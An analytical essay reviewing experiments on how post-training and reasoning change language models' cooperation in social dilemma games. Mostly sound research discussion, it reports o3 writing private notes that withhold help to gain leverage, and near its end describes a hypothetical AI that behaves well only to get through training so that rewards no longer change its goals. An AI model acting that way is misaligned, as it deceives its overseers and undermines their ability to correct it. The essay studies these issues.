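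CoopShift also reports how often the models cooperated at different payoffs. In its public goods game, each player has one point to keep or contribute, and every contributed point pays a fixed return to each player. With three players and a return of 0.6, everyone gets 1.8 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, while a single player who holds back gets 2.2. A lower return makes contributing more expensive, since the giver loses 0.2 of a point when the return is 0.8 and 0.6 when it is 0.4. These are the average contribution rates with 40 rounds visible, in percentages:

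| Return to each player | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 59.8 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 43.2 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 33.7 |
| Aligned | 42.2 | 38.7 | 35.6 | 31.4 |

The base models contributed a little under 60 per cent of the time, however much of their payoff they had to give up. Fine-tuned models contributed less often, and less still as they had to give up more. The gap was wider in the donation game. At its most favourable payoffs, the cooperation rate fell from 54.3 per cent in the base models to 15.9 per cent after fine-tuning and 11.7 per cent in the aligned checkpoints. But in the traveler's dilemma, the post-trained models cooperated more than the base models by making higher claims.

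### Were the base models cooperating at all?

It would be easy to conclude that pretraining produces a cooperative model and post-training spoils it. The results for the separate lineages make this doubtful. Here are the contribution rates in the public goods game when the return was 0.8:

| Lineage | Method behind the aligned checkpoint | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
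| SmolLM2 1.7B | DPO | 99.8% | 40.7% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 98.6% | 35.6% | 3.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B (from Llama 3.1) | DPO | 98.5% | 50.6% | 45.4% |
| Zephyr 7B (from Mistral) | DPO | 47.9% | 56.8% | 90.6% |
| InternLM2 7B | RLHF | 36.9% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | DPO | 20.3% | 8.5% | 16.1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B (from Qwen3) | RLHF | 16.8% | 63.9% | 50.7% |

The whole fall in the average contribution rate comes from three lineages whose base models contributed almost every time. In the other four, the average rose from 30 per cent in the base models to 44 per cent after fine-tuning and 53 per cent in the aligned checkpoints.

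A rate of 99 per cent could come from a strong disposition to cooperate, or from a model that gives the same answer to every question. Comparing games with different incentives helps to tell these apart. In the donation game, giving nothing always earns more in the current round. In the volunteer's dilemma, it pays to volunteer only if nobody else does. In the assurance game, joining is the best choice if enough others join. The table gives each base model's average cooperation rate with 40 rounds visible:

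| Base model | Donation | Volunteer | Assurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeekMath | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 | 89% | 98% | 99% |
| Mistral | 48% | 51% | 73% |
| InternLM2 | 42% | 36% | 41% |
| OLMo 3 | 2% | 57% | 96% |
| Qwen3 | 1% | 91% | 100% |

Only OLMo 3 and Qwen3 clearly played differently from one game to another. InternLM2 cooperated about 40 per cent of the time in all three games, and Mistral's rate was close to 50 per cent in two of them. SmolLM2 almost always cooperated, yet its claims in the traveler's dilemma averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100. A generous player would be unlikely to play this way, but a model that tends to pick the first option could. In *The Memory Curse*, the label for contributing was A0 and the label for the highest claim was A3. If CoopShift listed its options in a similar order,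 a model that always chose the first would look perfectly cooperative in one game and selfish in the other.

After fine-tuning, SmolLM2 donated in about 10 per cent of cases, volunteered in 38 per cent and joined the project in roughly 95 per cent. The apparent loss of cooperation may therefore be the model starting to respond to the game it is playing.

Liu and colleagues answer part of this worry by noting that the base models also wrote a rationale before each choice, and that some of them do respond to the history: cooperation by the InternLM2 and Qwen3 base models fell by 7.6 and 6.0 points when they could see more of it. That is fair, but a model that cooperates 99 per cent of the time regardless of the history cannot show a memory curse, so comparing it with a fine-tuned model that responds to the history will show an "amplification" almost automatically.

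The better evidence comes from the two lineages whose base models distinguished between the games. In OLMo 3, more history raised cooperation by 1.7 points in the base model, but lowered it by 13.5 after fine-tuning and by 8.9 after DPO. In the Nemotron lineage, which starts from Qwen3, the decline grew from 6.0 points to 10.9 and then 19.7. These results still support the claim that post-training makes a long history more harmful to cooperation, though they come from two lineages instead of seven.

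The claim that post-training lowers cooperation in general has less support. Across the five games other than trust and the traveler's dilemma, OLMo 3's average cooperation rate with 40 rounds visible fell from 42 to 26 per cent after fine-tuning, but Nemotron's barely changed, from 46.0 to 45.5 per cent.

The aligned stage shows no common effect either. In the public goods game, DeepSeekMath's contributions almost disappeared between the fine-tuned and aligned checkpoints, while Zephyr's rose by 34 points. The two changes roughly cancel in the average. The difference should not be surprising, since this stage trained DeepSeekMath on mathematics and Zephyr on which answers raters prefer.

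All seven lineages are also small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may behave differently, but size alone doesn't prevent the memory curse. In Liu and colleagues' earlier public goods game, with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B contributed every time and the larger GPT-OSS-120B contributed 4 per cent of the time.

### Holding the past fixed

Because these games used self-play, the partners changed along with the player. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and ran further tests that gave different checkpoints the same history.

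One test used made-up histories, such as one in which everyone had cooperated or one in which only the partners had. Each prompt showed the model 0, 2, 10 or 40 rounds of such a history and asked for one decision. Half of the prompts described the round as the last, and the other half gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and told the model to maximize its long-run points. A strategic player has more reason to cooperate if the game will continue.

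In the resource game, the prospect of more rounds raised restraint by 6 points in the base models, 14 after fine-tuning and 25 in the aligned checkpoints. This steady increase didn't appear in the other games, so it may not reflect a growing grasp of strategy. In the public goods game, the effects at the same three stages were −0.1, +2.5 and −3.9 points. In the traveler's dilemma, the prospect of future rounds lowered claims at every stage, although repetition should make high claims easier to sustain. Unlike GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro in Affonso's games, these small models mostly didn't defect sharply in the last round. The published averages combine all the histories, so it's unclear whether a long record harmed the aligned checkpoints more than the base models.

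Another test used real records from the public goods games of the fine-tuned and aligned checkpoints. Liu and colleagues showed these records to both kinds of checkpoint, or hid them, and asked for a new decision. The table gives the effect of seeing the record on the contribution rate:

| Instruction | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another round is very likely | −16.3 points | −22.0 points |
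| This is the last round | −15.7 points | −12.0 points |

Seeing the record of earlier rounds lowered contributions in all four cases, even in a last round, where contributing costs the same regardless of earlier play. The aligned checkpoints reacted more strongly than the fine-tuned ones when the game was likely to continue and less strongly when it was ending, but the interval for this reversal runs from −24.3 to +2.5 points, so the reversal may not be real. Hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which could have affected contributions on its own.

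This test supports the idea that a record of actual play reduces cooperation when the partner is held constant. But it did not include the base models, so the central comparison, between base and post-trained models, still depends on self-play.

CoopShift also compared repeated play with one-off decisions. In one-off public goods games, the aligned checkpoints contributed 8.6 points more than the fine-tuned ones. In repeated play with 40 rounds visible, they contributed 0.8 points less. In the volunteer's dilemma, the aligned checkpoints were 2.7 points ahead in one-off games but 7.3 points behind in repeated play, and the difference moved in the same direction in all seven lineages. A developer who tested only one-off decisions could conclude that the later training had made the model more cooperative, even though it had not done so in repeated play.

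### One lineage through seven checkpoints

NVIDIA, which made Nemotron-Cascade, published more of its intermediate checkpoints than the three in the main comparison. Liu and colleagues tested seven in order, with a slightly different set of payoffs. The averages cover the same six games as before:

| Latest training | Cooperation, 40 rounds visible | Change from two rounds to 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
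| Pretraining only | 54.5% | −6.4 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.8% | −10.6 points |
| RLHF | 38.7% | −19.9 points |
| Reinforcement learning on following instructions | 55.9% | −11.7 points |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 57.5% | −11.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 55.5% | −7.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning on software repair | 54.3% | −10.4 points |

The main comparison uses the checkpoint after RLHF as its aligned model. Of the seven checkpoints, this one cooperated least and had the largest memory curse. The next stage rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers, which has no obvious connection to social dilemmas, yet cooperation rose by 17 points. The finished model cooperated about as often as the base model. Its cooperation still fell 4 points more than the base model's with a longer history, but after the training on code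 the difference had been only about 1 point, well within the variation between runs.

In this lineage, average cooperation fell by 16 points and then recovered by about the same amount, so comparing only the base model with the finished one would have shown no change. Nobody knows whether another lineage would follow the same path, but two commercial versions with similar cooperation rates could also have had large swings between them.

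### Other comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models

Work before CoopShift also found a contrast between base and post-trained models. Chan and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models stories based on the prisoner's dilemma and on punishing someone who had broken an agreement, as well as the dictator and ultimatum games described earlier. As in the earlier games, size mattered mainly for the instruction-trained models. The larger ones recommended cooperation more often and were more likely to choose a punishment proportional to the harm.

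This seems to contradict CoopShift, since instruction training here went along with more cooperation. But GPT-3 gave one-off advice to characters in stories, while the CoopShift models played for points against copies of themselves. Advice that sounds kind and sensible is close to what instruction training rewards, so a model might well give it in a story and still defect in a points game.

The prisoner's dilemma results also rely on flawed stories, many of which did not describe that game. Chan and colleagues estimated from spot checks that 85 per cent of the machine-written stories for it were wrongly approved. Telling the models that an interaction would happen once, or would repeat forever, made no significant difference in any game, so the cooperative advice was probably not a strategy for repeated play.

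In a smaller test, Chan and colleagues argued with text-davinci-003, the latest model in the series, about its advice. Its first recommendation was cooperative in 29 of 36 conversations, and it changed its recommendation in only 12, even though they sometimes told it that the other party was an enemy. They saw this as a risk because a model shouldn't keep recommending cooperation when there is good evidence that the other side can't be trusted.

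Base models can predict how people bargain and cooperate, even if they play many games almost at random themselves. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) used 120 pairs of base and aligned models to predict more than 10,000 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. The base models predicted better than the aligned models by nearly ten to one. The aligned models were better at predicting decisions in one-shot textbook games and in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history to react to.

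Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment pushes models toward predicting what people are supposed to do, at the expense of predicting what they do once reciprocity and retaliation set in. This doesn't show how base or aligned models would play, because predicting someone else's move is a different task from choosing one. It does suggest that pretraining teaches models something about how people respond to cooperation and betrayal, and that a base model's answers to a game prompt may not reveal that knowledge.

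### Training a model to cooperate

The comparisons so far involve training that developers did for other reasons. Liu and colleagues also changed a model's cooperation on purpose. They collected written reasoning from the public goods game and kept only the passages that looked ahead to long-term consequences. They then trained Mistral 7B on these passages with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that can change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. The adapter saw no examples from the other three games. The table gives cooperation rates, in percentages, for the original and the tuned model:

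| Game | Original, 2 rounds visible | Tuned, 2 rounds visible | Original, 80 rounds visible | Tuned, 80 rounds visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods (used in training) | 74.9 | 99.9 | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 25.2 | 71.0 | 16.6 | 95.9 |
| Trust game | 37.8 | 92.1 | 34.8 | 100.0 |

The effect transferred to games outside the training data. The cooperative option had a different label in the traveler's dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma, so the tuned model hadn't just learned to output one label. Its scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and coding stayed about the same or improved slightly. The effect was least stable in the traveler's dilemma, where between 12 and 25 per cent of runs at some history lengths ended in a race to the lowest claim.

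Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that looking ahead protects a model from the memory curse. They selected the passages for their reasoning, not for the final choice, but 98 per cent of those selected ended in cooperation. The model may have learned to think further ahead or simply to cooperate, and they acknowledge that their design doesn't fully separate these. Training a second adapter on cooperative choices with some other kind of reasoning would help distinguish them. The training also raised cooperation everywhere, even with only two rounds visible, which suggests that it did more than repair a problem with long histories.

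Relying on self-play is a serious limitation here too, because it can't show whether the tuned model would punish a defector. A few games against an opponent that always defects would show this, and a firm would want to know it before letting the model deal with outsiders.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning for other targets, producing separate "rational" and "moral" agents, and compared the prices they set when they met each other. A researcher could test whether defection spreads between games as easily as cooperation did by repeating the Mistral experiment with public goods reasoning that ends in keeping the money. Training the model that already has the cooperative adapter on the same reasoning would also show how easily its cooperation can be undone, which is what the hardening claim is about.

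## What training for reasoning does to cooperation

Many version changes since late 2024 also replaced an ordinary model with a reasoning model. If reasoning makes a model less cooperative, it could explain much of the apparent drift between generations, including the decline in cooperation by OpenAI's mini and nano models.

This could happen in two ways. Writing a long analysis before each choice could itself lead a model to defect, for instance because the analysis shows that defection earns more. Or the reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model could change its disposition, so that it defects even when it answers immediately. The difference matters to a firm whose purchasing agent became less cooperative after an upgrade, because switching reasoning off should restore the old behaviour if the written analysis is responsible, but not if the training is.

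A clean test would need to measure cooperation in one model lineage before and after reasoning training, each time with and without written reasoning. None of the studies below has all four measurements, but several have two.

### One-shot games with and without reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested five pairs of models on six games, with 100 trials per model and game. Three pairs are separately released models, such as GPT-4o and o1. The other two are Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, each with extended thinking off and on.

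Three of the games measure giving, and three measure punishment. The giving games are the dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who then receives 200, and a public goods game in which four players each keep 100 points or put them in a pot that doubles. In the first punishment game, an ultimatum game, the model states the minimum offer it would accept. In the second, the model has given points to a partner who gave nothing, and can give up 6 points to remove 30 from that partner. In the third, the model is a bystander who has seen one player take points from another, and can punish the taker on the same terms. The prompts set no goal and describe future interaction as uncertain.

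The table gives the results without and then with reasoning, in percentages, for all the games except the ultimatum game:

| Pair | Share given as dictator | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Punished own partner | Punished as bystander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
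| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

Models gave less with reasoning in every pair and every game, though the size of the drop varied widely. Punishment changed less consistently. With reasoning, models in all five pairs punished less as victims, but DeepSeek and Claude punished slightly more as bystanders. The minimum acceptable offer fell in three pairs and rose in two, with the larger rise, from 10 to 22 per cent, between DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Li and Shirado describe o1 as withdrawing from both helping and punishing, without becoming aggressive. That fits self-interest, since a player who doesn't punish saves 6 points.

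The size of some of these changes is doubtful. In Li and Shirado's prompts, "Option A" always came first and stood for cooperating or punishing. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it in 96 to 100 per cent of trials in all four games with this layout, so it could have been favouring the label or the position. Affonso's repeated games randomised both, and there the same model cooperated only 8.3 per cent of the time. But a label bias can't explain the whole result, because reasoning also lowered giving in the dictator game, which has no lettered options. GPT-4o also chose Option A in only 13 per cent of the trials in which it could punish its own partner.

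Three of the five pairs can't show whether a difference comes from written reasoning or from reasoning training. Li and Shirado assume that the two models in each pair share similar training data and foundations because the models were released close together. That may be true, but OpenAI could have changed many other things between GPT-4o and o1.

The Claude and Qwen pairs are more informative. Both models had been through reasoning training, yet with thinking off they cooperated in all 100 prisoner's dilemmas. So the training evidently didn't remove their tendency to cooperate in quick answers, unless that tendency was partly a preference for Option A. With thinking on, Qwen stopped cooperating altogether, while Claude hardly changed. The effect of written reasoning can therefore differ greatly between models, even in the same game.

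### Asking an ordinary model to reason

Li and Shirado also tested the effect of written reasoning without reasoning training. They had GPT-4o write a set number of reasoning steps before playing the public goods game, and re-prompted it if the number was wrong. Its contribution rate was 96 per cent without these steps. The rate fell by roughly 60 per cent with five or six steps, and was 33 per cent with fifteen. In one five-step answer, GPT-4o compared the consequences of each option and finally considered uncertainty and self-interest, although the prompt hadn't mentioned self-interest.

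In this game, asking GPT-4o to reason produced 63 points of the 76-point gap between it and o1. Most of the gap could therefore have arisen without o1's training changing its disposition. The request also changed the answer format, since GPT-4o had to put its reasoning in a structured list, and Ye and colleagues found that a format change alone can sometimes affect cooperation a great deal.

In another condition, Li and Shirado showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to consider the outcomes and respond again. Cooperation fell by 58 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because the first answer was nearly always to cooperate. If GPT-4o tends to change any answer when asked to reconsider, cooperation would fall whatever the effect of reflection. Repeating the test with DeepSeek-V3, which usually kept its points, would show whether reflection makes models more likely to defect or just more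 likely to change their answer.

The paper takes its title from a 2012 study by Rand and colleagues, in which people who decided faster contributed more. Li and Shirado suggest that language models show the same pattern because human feedback taught them to cooperate, while their reasoning techniques come partly from programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This explanation is speculative, and the human finding is disputed.

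Finally, they had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, without telling them that the game would repeat. Groups with only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups with only o1 earned 740. These totals appear to count only what a group gained over keeping its points, which is at most 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. But GPT-4o contributed less and less in response, and groups with more o1 players earned less overall. A firm that switched to o1 could gain at its partners' expense at first, then lose the advantage as they adapted.

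### A public goods game with rewards and punishments

*Corrupted by Reasoning* tested whether models would spend tokens to keep cooperation going in a longer game. In each of 15 rounds, seven players receive 20 tokens each, choose between a group with sanctions and one without, and then decide how many tokens to contribute. Each group's pot grows by 60 per cent and is split equally among its members. Members of the group with sanctions can spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

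Players see what happened in the previous five rounds, but the others' identities change every round, so no player can build a relationship with a particular partner. The prompts include no goal. *Corrupted by Reasoning* counts a player as free-riding if it contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions | Earnings per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
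| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.8 |

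The four ordinary models contributed more than every reasoning model and never free-rode. People in the 2006 experiment that the game comes from contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama's figure. To enforce cooperation, people punished more often than they rewarded, while the ordinary models mostly gave rewards.

The groups followed four patterns over the 15 rounds. Some reached a high level of cooperation and kept it, and others alternated between taking part and withdrawing. In some, cooperation started well and slowly declined, and in the rest the players kept to a fixed strategy whatever happened. Several of these patterns can produce an average contribution of about half the tokens. For example, o1-preview and o3-mini at low effort both averaged a little over 9 tokens, but o1-preview often contributed at one extreme or the other, and o3-mini never contributed 15 or more.

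All the reasoning models in this experiment came from OpenAI, so it can't show whether other developers' reasoning models would do the same. It also doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning, because every model had to justify its decisions in words. GPT-4o wrote justifications and still never free-rode, which limits how far its result in Li and Shirado's one-shot game generalizes.

The three versions of o3-mini are the best evidence here on written reasoning, since they differ only in their effort setting. Contributions rose with effort, the opposite of what one would expect if longer analysis led to selfishness. But the rise at high effort may come from a single game, because the percentages for that setting fit exactly 105 decisions, the number in one game, and the paper gives no spread for the average earnings. The high-effort players also earned less than they would have if nobody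 had contributed or punished, probably because each punishment costs the two players involved a total of four tokens.

### Switching thinking on in the same model

Affonso's 25 models include two that played with thinking both off and on, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study also treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a pair, although they are separate models. The table gives percentages without and then with thinking:

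| Pair | Cooperation | Reciprocation | Forgiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 → 39.3 | 68.5 → 67.9 | 5.1 → 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 → 26.5 | 54.0 → 50.1 | 11.1 → 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 31.0 → 36.6 | 54.8 → 50.7 | 8.8 → 22.8 |

Thinking barely changed the cooperation rates of Haiku and Gemini. The approximate 95 per cent intervals for the change run from −5 to +4 points for Haiku and from −5.5 to +1.5 points for Gemini, which rules out an effect as large as Qwen's in the one-shot games. Thinking did raise the scores for strategic depth in all three pairs, and it cut Gemini's forgiveness rate by two-fifths. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than V3 and forgave far more often, though it never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma or public goods game.

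Differences between the games may explain part of the contrast. In a one-shot dilemma, a player who reasons carefully about its own payoff will defect. In a ten-round game against tit-for-tat, the same reasoning can lead it to cooperate until near the end. Longer reasoning could therefore make a player more selfish in one game and more reliable in the other, even if its goal stays the same.

Another possible reason is that Affonso's models could still reason in their visible answers when thinking was off. The study collected 545,691 visible responses of at least 30 characters and analysed them as reasoning. So it probably compared short visible explanations with longer hidden ones. This comparison shows that extra thinking adds little in these games, but it doesn't show what would happen if the models had to answer with a single letter.

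Liu and colleagues removed the written reasoning in one version of the experiments in *The Memory Curse*. With five earlier rounds of the prisoner's dilemma visible, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 85.4 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 36.2 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, the rates were 25.3 and 20.6 per cent. Written reasoning therefore made cooperation fall with far fewer rounds visible, but cooperation also collapsed without it once the history was long enough. The results without reasoning varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 28 points at 40 rounds.

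When they answered directly, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in virtually every round, no matter how much history they could see. As with the base models that always gave the same answer, a drop in cooperation once they reasoned might only mean that they had started to respond to the payoffs.

### Newer models defect without thinking

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six more models on one-shot versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, the trust game and a three-player public goods game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had reasoning set to low. Gemini 3 Flash counts as two of the six because it was tested both with medium reasoning and with none. The others were the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o and a July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B without built-in thinking.

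All the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, including Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its points in roughly 80 per cent of cases. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the failure to cooperate is no longer limited to reasoning models. In a footnote, they speculate that developers now train all their models, including those without built-in thinking, on reasoning that earlier models wrote. A model could then learn the conclusion that defection is advantageous without working through the steps that led to it.

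The conjecture is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Every prompt instructed the models to maximize their own points, which in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma means defecting. Newer models may follow this instruction better. GPT-4o received the same instruction, and some of its cooperation looks like confusion. In some of its explanations, it identified one option as better whatever the others did, then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

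Tewolde and colleagues asked every model except the non-reasoning Gemini to write out its reasoning before choosing, so Qwen reasoned first even though it has no built-in thinking. Only Gemini 3 Flash, with its reasoning setting off, shows that a recent model can defect without first writing out its reasoning. Because it can reason when that setting is on, its reasoning training could still be responsible for the defection.

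Qwen3-30B with thinking off cooperated every time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, but the version in *CoopEval* defected. The two versions may really differ, but the instruction to maximize points and the request for reasoning could also explain the result. Running both versions on both sets of prompts would settle the question, and this would be easy because Qwen's weights are public.

### What restores cooperation

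Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules to give selfish players a reason to cooperate. In their prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If they sign a contract under which a lone defector gives the cooperator 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so even a selfish player should cooperate.

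Players could also hand their decision to a mediator, whose plan everyone knew in advance. For example, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both use it, and defect for a player who uses it alone. Nobody can then exploit a player who delegates. The models themselves wrote and voted on the proposals for both contracts and mediators.

The remaining rule changes used repeated play, with an 80 per cent chance of another round. Players either kept the same partner or changed partners and saw a record of each one's past behaviour. With the same partner, grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma whenever the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent, so 80 per cent was high enough.

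In the table, 0 per cent means that the players earned what they would if all defected, and 100 per cent what they would if all cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually move to the models that earn the most:

| Rule | Six models equally common | After users switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | – |
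| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

So the newer models could cooperate, even though they defected in one-shot games. They cooperated when it raised their own payoff, and they mostly cited their own payoff and strategy when explaining their choices. GPT-4o cooperated the most of the six models without a mediator, a contract or a repeated partner, but earned the least when it had one of these. A buyer who compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 only in one-shot games would miss this.

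Reputation worked poorly, and it worked even less well when players had more information. Models were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. Under the reputation rules, the models other than Gemini free-rode in the public goods game and undercut in the traveler's dilemma in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds. An agent that deals with many suppliers once each is in a similar position, so a good contract may do more than supplier ratings to keep it cooperative.

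Gemini 3 Flash was also tested with and without reasoning. Its average score with a repeated partner was 63 per cent with reasoning and 65 per cent without. With a mediator, the averages were 87 and 85 per cent. These scores measure earnings rather than cooperation rates, but they fit Affonso's finding that reasoning makes little difference in repeated games.

### How much of the change between versions reasoning explains

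Model series that gain reasoning don't always become less cooperative. Google's Flash series became more cooperative in Affonso's games, as did OpenAI's models between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in de Melo and colleagues' experiment. De Melo and colleagues caution that their older and newer models also differ in training data, size, human feedback and safety training, so neither rise shows that reasoning increases cooperation. Other changes between versions can outweigh whatever effect reasoning training has.

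Reasoning models also differ from one another. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 private notes that models wrote before acting in a task where models lose nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 gave explicit reasons for withholding help, such as gaining leverage, in 39.3 per cent of its notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, never did so, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4. The notes may justify choices the models had already made, but the difference makes it hard to attribute o3's behaviour to reasoning in general. In CoopShift, the DeepSeekMath and Nemotron lineages also responded very differently to reinforcement learning on mathematics.

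In one-shot games, then, written reasoning could explain most of a drop like the one from GPT-4o to o1. It is a much weaker explanation for changes in repeated games. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell by 32 points from GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-5 Mini, while turning on thinking changed cooperation by 2 points or less in Haiku and Gemini. OpenAI's models may react more strongly to reasoning than those two. A researcher could check by running GPT-5 Mini in the same games at its lowest reasoning setting. If it still defected, its training would be the more likely cause.

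Even then, the training could have changed many things besides reasoning. Testing Tewolde and colleagues' conjecture would require an open model with no reasoning training. A researcher could fine-tune one copy on mathematics problems with full written reasoning and another on the same problems with only the answers. Both copies would then play the games without writing anything first. If cooperation fell only in the copy trained on written reasoning, that would support the conjecture.

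## What changes between versions say about hardening

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent turns down any deal that gives the firm less than 40 per cent of the surplus, and keeps doing so through three successive versions of the underlying model. Perhaps nobody tried to change this, and later training happened not to affect it. Perhaps the developer tried, but the training had little effect. Or perhaps the developer could easily have changed it but didn't want to, because customers liked the results.

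Testing successive versions can show whether a disposition persists when nobody tries to change it. Only a failed attempt to change it would be evidence of hardening, so someone has to train against the disposition and measure the effect. If customers or competition keep it in place, the evidence is in what they choose and gain, and the model's weights may have nothing to do with it.

A researcher could test for hardening by training an early and a later checkpoint from the same lineage on the same 1,000 examples of defection. If the early checkpoint's cooperation rate fell from 70 to 40 per cent and the later one's fell only from 70 to 60, the disposition would have hardened, because the same training changed it less. Comparing two released versions shows how much the rate changed, but not whether the training between them encouraged cooperation or defection, or how strongly.

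### Why some researchers expect early choices to last

The concern comes largely from people who study conflict between future AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent futures with vast amounts of suffering, considers designing powerful AI systems to be more cooperative one of the most promising ways to do this. Jesse Clifton, a co-author of the GPT-3 study by Chan and colleagues, set out part of the case in a series of posts with two others, including *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

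The introduction to the series, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, raises two concerns about timing. One is that AI systems could lock in catastrophic bargaining decisions even if they faithfully try to do what their owners want. The other is that a system might begin to behave well only to get through training. Rewards would then no longer change its real goals, because it would produce the rewarded behaviour whatever those goals were. Before that point, even a crude change to the training tasks might make it less spiteful or less inclined to take risks. The introduction adds that measuring and training cooperation in today's language models could help with both problems.

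Bargaining decisions can also become fixed because committing first gives an advantage. The post *The Commitment Races problem* illustrates the danger with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to give way, so both have a reason to do it quickly. If they do it at the same moment, they crash. The post also describes two hypothetical AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently.

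Such a disagreement can arise even when each side's demand follows from a respectable definition of fairness. Suppose two firms must divide 100 units of water, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains, which gives each firm 50 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each firm the same fraction of the most it could get, here two-thirds, so the first firm gets about 67 units and the second about 33. If the first firm's AI punishes anyone who leaves its firm less than 67 units, and the second's punishes anyone who leaves its firm less than 50, they will end up in conflict.

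A more recent research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes how early systems could bind later ones. In one example, two AIs each commit a successor to demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource, before either can check what the other has done. Making the commitments revocable might not help, because an AI that backs down when the demands clash gives the other side a reason to demand more.

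The agenda is mainly about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, they could agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. An AI could also adopt a surrogate goal, which is something it starts to care about so that others threaten that instead of what its owners value. A developer might accidentally rule this out by forbidding its AI to change its values without human approval, since a war could leave no humans to ask.

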